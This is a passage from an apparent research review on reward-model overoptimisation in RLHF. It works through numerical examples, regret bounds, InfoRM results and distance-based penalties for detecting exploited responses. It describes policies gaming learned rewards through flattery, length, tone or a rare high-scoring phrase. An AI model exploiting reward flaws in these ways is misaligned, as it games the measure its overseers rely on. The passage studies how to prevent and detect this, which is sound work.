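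These results are evidence against the idea that a reward model needs wider feature coverage to withstand optimisation, but they don't show that compression is always safe. The bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the labels, including length if annotators favour long answers. It also can't protect against a behaviour that is harmless in the labelled responses but harmful when the policy takes it to an extreme.

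*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes a way to keep the information without letting it affect the score. Its encoder splits the features into two vectors, and the reward head reads only one of them. A decoder has to reconstruct the original features from both, so the encoder can't just discard information. An adversarial head is trained to predict preferences from the vector the reward head doesn't read, and the encoder is trained to make it fail. Information that predicts preferences should therefore end up in the vector the reward head reads.

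This is appealing because it separates coverage from compression. In the tone example, tone never predicts a preference, so it can move to the vector that the reward head ignores, which removes the exploit but keeps the information about tone. The researchers report better policies and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But the training uses only labelled pairs, and those labels again determine which vector each trait goes into. If confident answers had won more often in the labelled data for some unrelated reason, the adversarial head would push tone into the vector that affects the reward.

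Neither method exposes the reward model to the new responses, but self-supervised training on policy samples could. GRM and GRAM suggest that extra text can improve a reward model's features, but only quality judgements can show whether it has become better at scoring the policy's responses.

### Do fewer average errors mean less exploitation?

The earlier example showed that a rare flaw can make an accurate reward model exploitable. Such a flaw can also remove much of the gain in gold reward from optimization. Suppose 1% of the SFT model's responses contain a phrase that earns them a top score, although their quality is only average, and the reward model orders all other pairs perfectly. The flaw lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, but best-of-100 selects one of these average responses 63% of the time.

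The table compares this reward model with a perfect one and with a much less accurate one whose errors are spread evenly. The less accurate model's score is the gold reward plus enough normally distributed noise to reduce its accuracy to 70%. Gold reward is measured in standard deviations above the average SFT response.

| n | Chance of finding the phrase | Perfect model | 99% accurate, rare large errors | 70% accurate, even noise |
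|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.51 | 0.92 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.24 | 0.00 | 1.91 |

The 99% model produces the full pattern of overoptimization, even though all the responses come from the same distribution as the training pairs. Results with the 70% model never decline, and at n = 100 they are better than with the 99% model.

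Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much an improvement helps a policy. If better features halved the share of affected responses, accuracy would rise by half a point and the gold reward at n = 100 by 0.60. Raising the noisy model's accuracy by five points, to 75%, would increase the gold reward by only 0.30. A self-supervised method that gains several points on a benchmark may therefore help a policy less than one that removes a single rare failure.

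The same problem limits theoretical guarantees. The *regret* of a policy is how much gold reward it gives up compared with the best policy available. Ackermann and colleagues cite Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), who put their result in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $e$ be the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward, $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest learned reward and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest gold reward. Then

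$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|e| + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|e|$$

where $J$ is average gold reward. Both averages on the right are over responses from optimised policies, whereas training reduces the error on labelled responses.

Suppose the SFT model gives one particular response with probability 0.001. Its gold reward is −5, but the reward model gives it +5, and every other response gets 0 from both. The average error on SFT responses is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01. A policy trained with a KL penalty of 0.5 makes each response $e^{r/0.5}$ times as likely before normalising, where $r$ is the reward model's score. The bad response then makes up 96% of the policy's output, and the average gold reward is −4.8. With a penalty of 1, its share is only 13%. A larger penalty helps, but how much it helps depends on the error on this one response, which barely affects the average.

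Reducing the reward model's error on samples from $\hat\pi$ shrinks one term of the bound. The other term depends on responses that the best policy would write, which may never appear among the samples because the reward model underrates them. Training on the policy's own output can therefore correct overrated responses more readily than underrated ones, and even correcting the overrated ones requires judgements of them.

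A low enough average error on SFT responses gives some protection against exploitation. If the optimised policies make no response more than $W$ times as likely as the SFT model does, their average error is at most $W$ times the error on SFT responses. In the example $W$ is about 960, so an average error of 0.01 on SFT responses guarantees almost nothing, while an error of 0.00001 would limit the policies' average error to about 0.01. Reward models that disagree with annotators on 30% of pairs are far less accurate than that.

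*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the InfoRM experiments to four language models trained on human preferences. In these experiments, a reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs revealed little about the policy trained against it. The table gives accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs and on RewardBench, with the standard reward model first and InfoRM second. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy trained against InfoRM and the percentage on which it preferred the rival policy; the rest were ties. The rival was trained against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, while the InfoRM policy had no penalty.

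| Model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.6 / 73.7 | 64.9 / 68.7 | 64.4 – 9.9 | 34.9 – 28.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4 / 73.6 | 68.9 / 71.2 | 63.1 – 12.1 | 25.1 – 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7 / 73.6 | 70.0 / 72.1 | 70.5 – 9.1 | 37.6 – 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7 / 74.4 | 77.3 / 78.5 | 62.1 – 14.7 | 29.7 – 37.8 |

Held-out accuracy never differed by more than 0.3 points, yet the policies' helpfulness differed greatly. On RewardBench, whose pairs are less familiar, InfoRM scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher, so accuracy on shifted pairs partly reflected the difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the two approaches were about level, and the other approach did better with two of the four models. InfoRM won 64% to 70% of harmlessness prompts against a standard reward model without a penalty, so much of its apparent advantage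 there depends on the baseline.

Miao and colleagues' finding of equal accuracy but unequal robustness is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' conjecture that reward models with equal held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well. It doesn't directly contradict the conjecture, because reward models with equal accuracy can have different losses. Miao and colleagues also had no gold reward in these experiments and instead tracked win rates judged by GPT-4, which fell late in training for the standard reward model. For InfoRM, win rates stayed stable on helpfulness prompts and declined somewhat on harmlessness prompts.

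### When better coverage can help

The best argument for coverage is that developers can act on a difference only if the features represent it. For example, they can lower the reward for responses unlike any that annotators compared, which requires no new labels. Miao and colleagues do this by subtracting a multiple $\gamma$ of the *Mahalanobis distance* from the reward. This distance measures how far a response's features lie from those of the average SFT response, relative to the spread of SFT responses in each direction.

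In the tone example, a response with tone 4 standard deviations above average is at distance 4. It gains 1.2 in score and loses $4\gamma$, so any $\gamma$ above 0.3 makes the exploit lower the net score. This works even if the developer doesn't know that people dislike the tone, but only if the features still register tone. Features that no longer distinguished tone would remove the exploit, but also the distance that flags it. However, a response with 4 extra units of a trait that people like, but that the labels never covered, gets the same deduction.

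Adding this penalty to InfoRM improved harmlessness, where some exploitation had remained. With Llama 2, GPT-4 rated the penalised policy's response better on 39.2% of harmlessness prompts and the unpenalised policy's better on 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. Both policies were trained with the same reward model, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect.

The distance can also be used to detect exploitation. Miao and colleagues flag a response if fewer than 1% of SFT responses would have a distance that large, and they track the flagged share during training. It rose sharply when exploitation appeared. They found that outliers corresponded to exploited responses in InfoRM's features but not in a standard reward model's, so the choice of features matters for detection even when accuracy is the same. However, GPT-4 identified the exploited responses from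 a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution and repetition, so an exploit that isn't on the list could have been missed. The flagged share is also a biased test of the penalty, because the penalty directly reduces the distance used for flagging.

Self-supervised learning on policy samples could strengthen such an alarm. InfoRM learns its features from labelled pairs, so they may not capture a habit that first appears during policy training. A contrastive or text-prediction loss on current responses could add that habit to the features, which would increase the measured distance between those responses and SFT responses. The experiments described here don't test any of the seven methods for this purpose. This approach would need a reward head that doesn't respond to the extra features, or the policy could exploit them before the penalty took effect.

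Better coverage can also make each label more useful. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, $p$ measures how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. Better features might act like a higher $p$, although the theory contains no features. With 10,000 comparisons, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 3.26 to 3.90 standard deviations. Matching that gain by labelling alone would take ten times as many comparisons. The clearest experimental sign of this effect comes from REED's results with 50 comparisons, where the reward networks started with no pretrained features.

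Repeated labelling addresses the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the effect of dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and training a new reward model on fresh comparisons in each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up, gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, one round gives a gold reward of 1.8 and four rounds give 4.3. They didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. The gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, which they associate with out-of-distribution failures, so fresh labels wouldn't remove the losses from ordinary noise.

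Policy samples show which responses are worth labelling. Suppose a phrase that wrongly earns a top score occurs in one SFT response in 10,000. A set of 10,000 labelled pairs would contain it about twice, too seldom to teach the reward model much. Once optimisation has put the phrase in most of the policy's samples, a few dozen comparisons between responses with and without it could correct the error. This requires features that distinguish the two kinds of response, and a self-supervised loss could help the reward model learn them. But the developer also has to pause policy training, draw the samples and pay someone to judge them.
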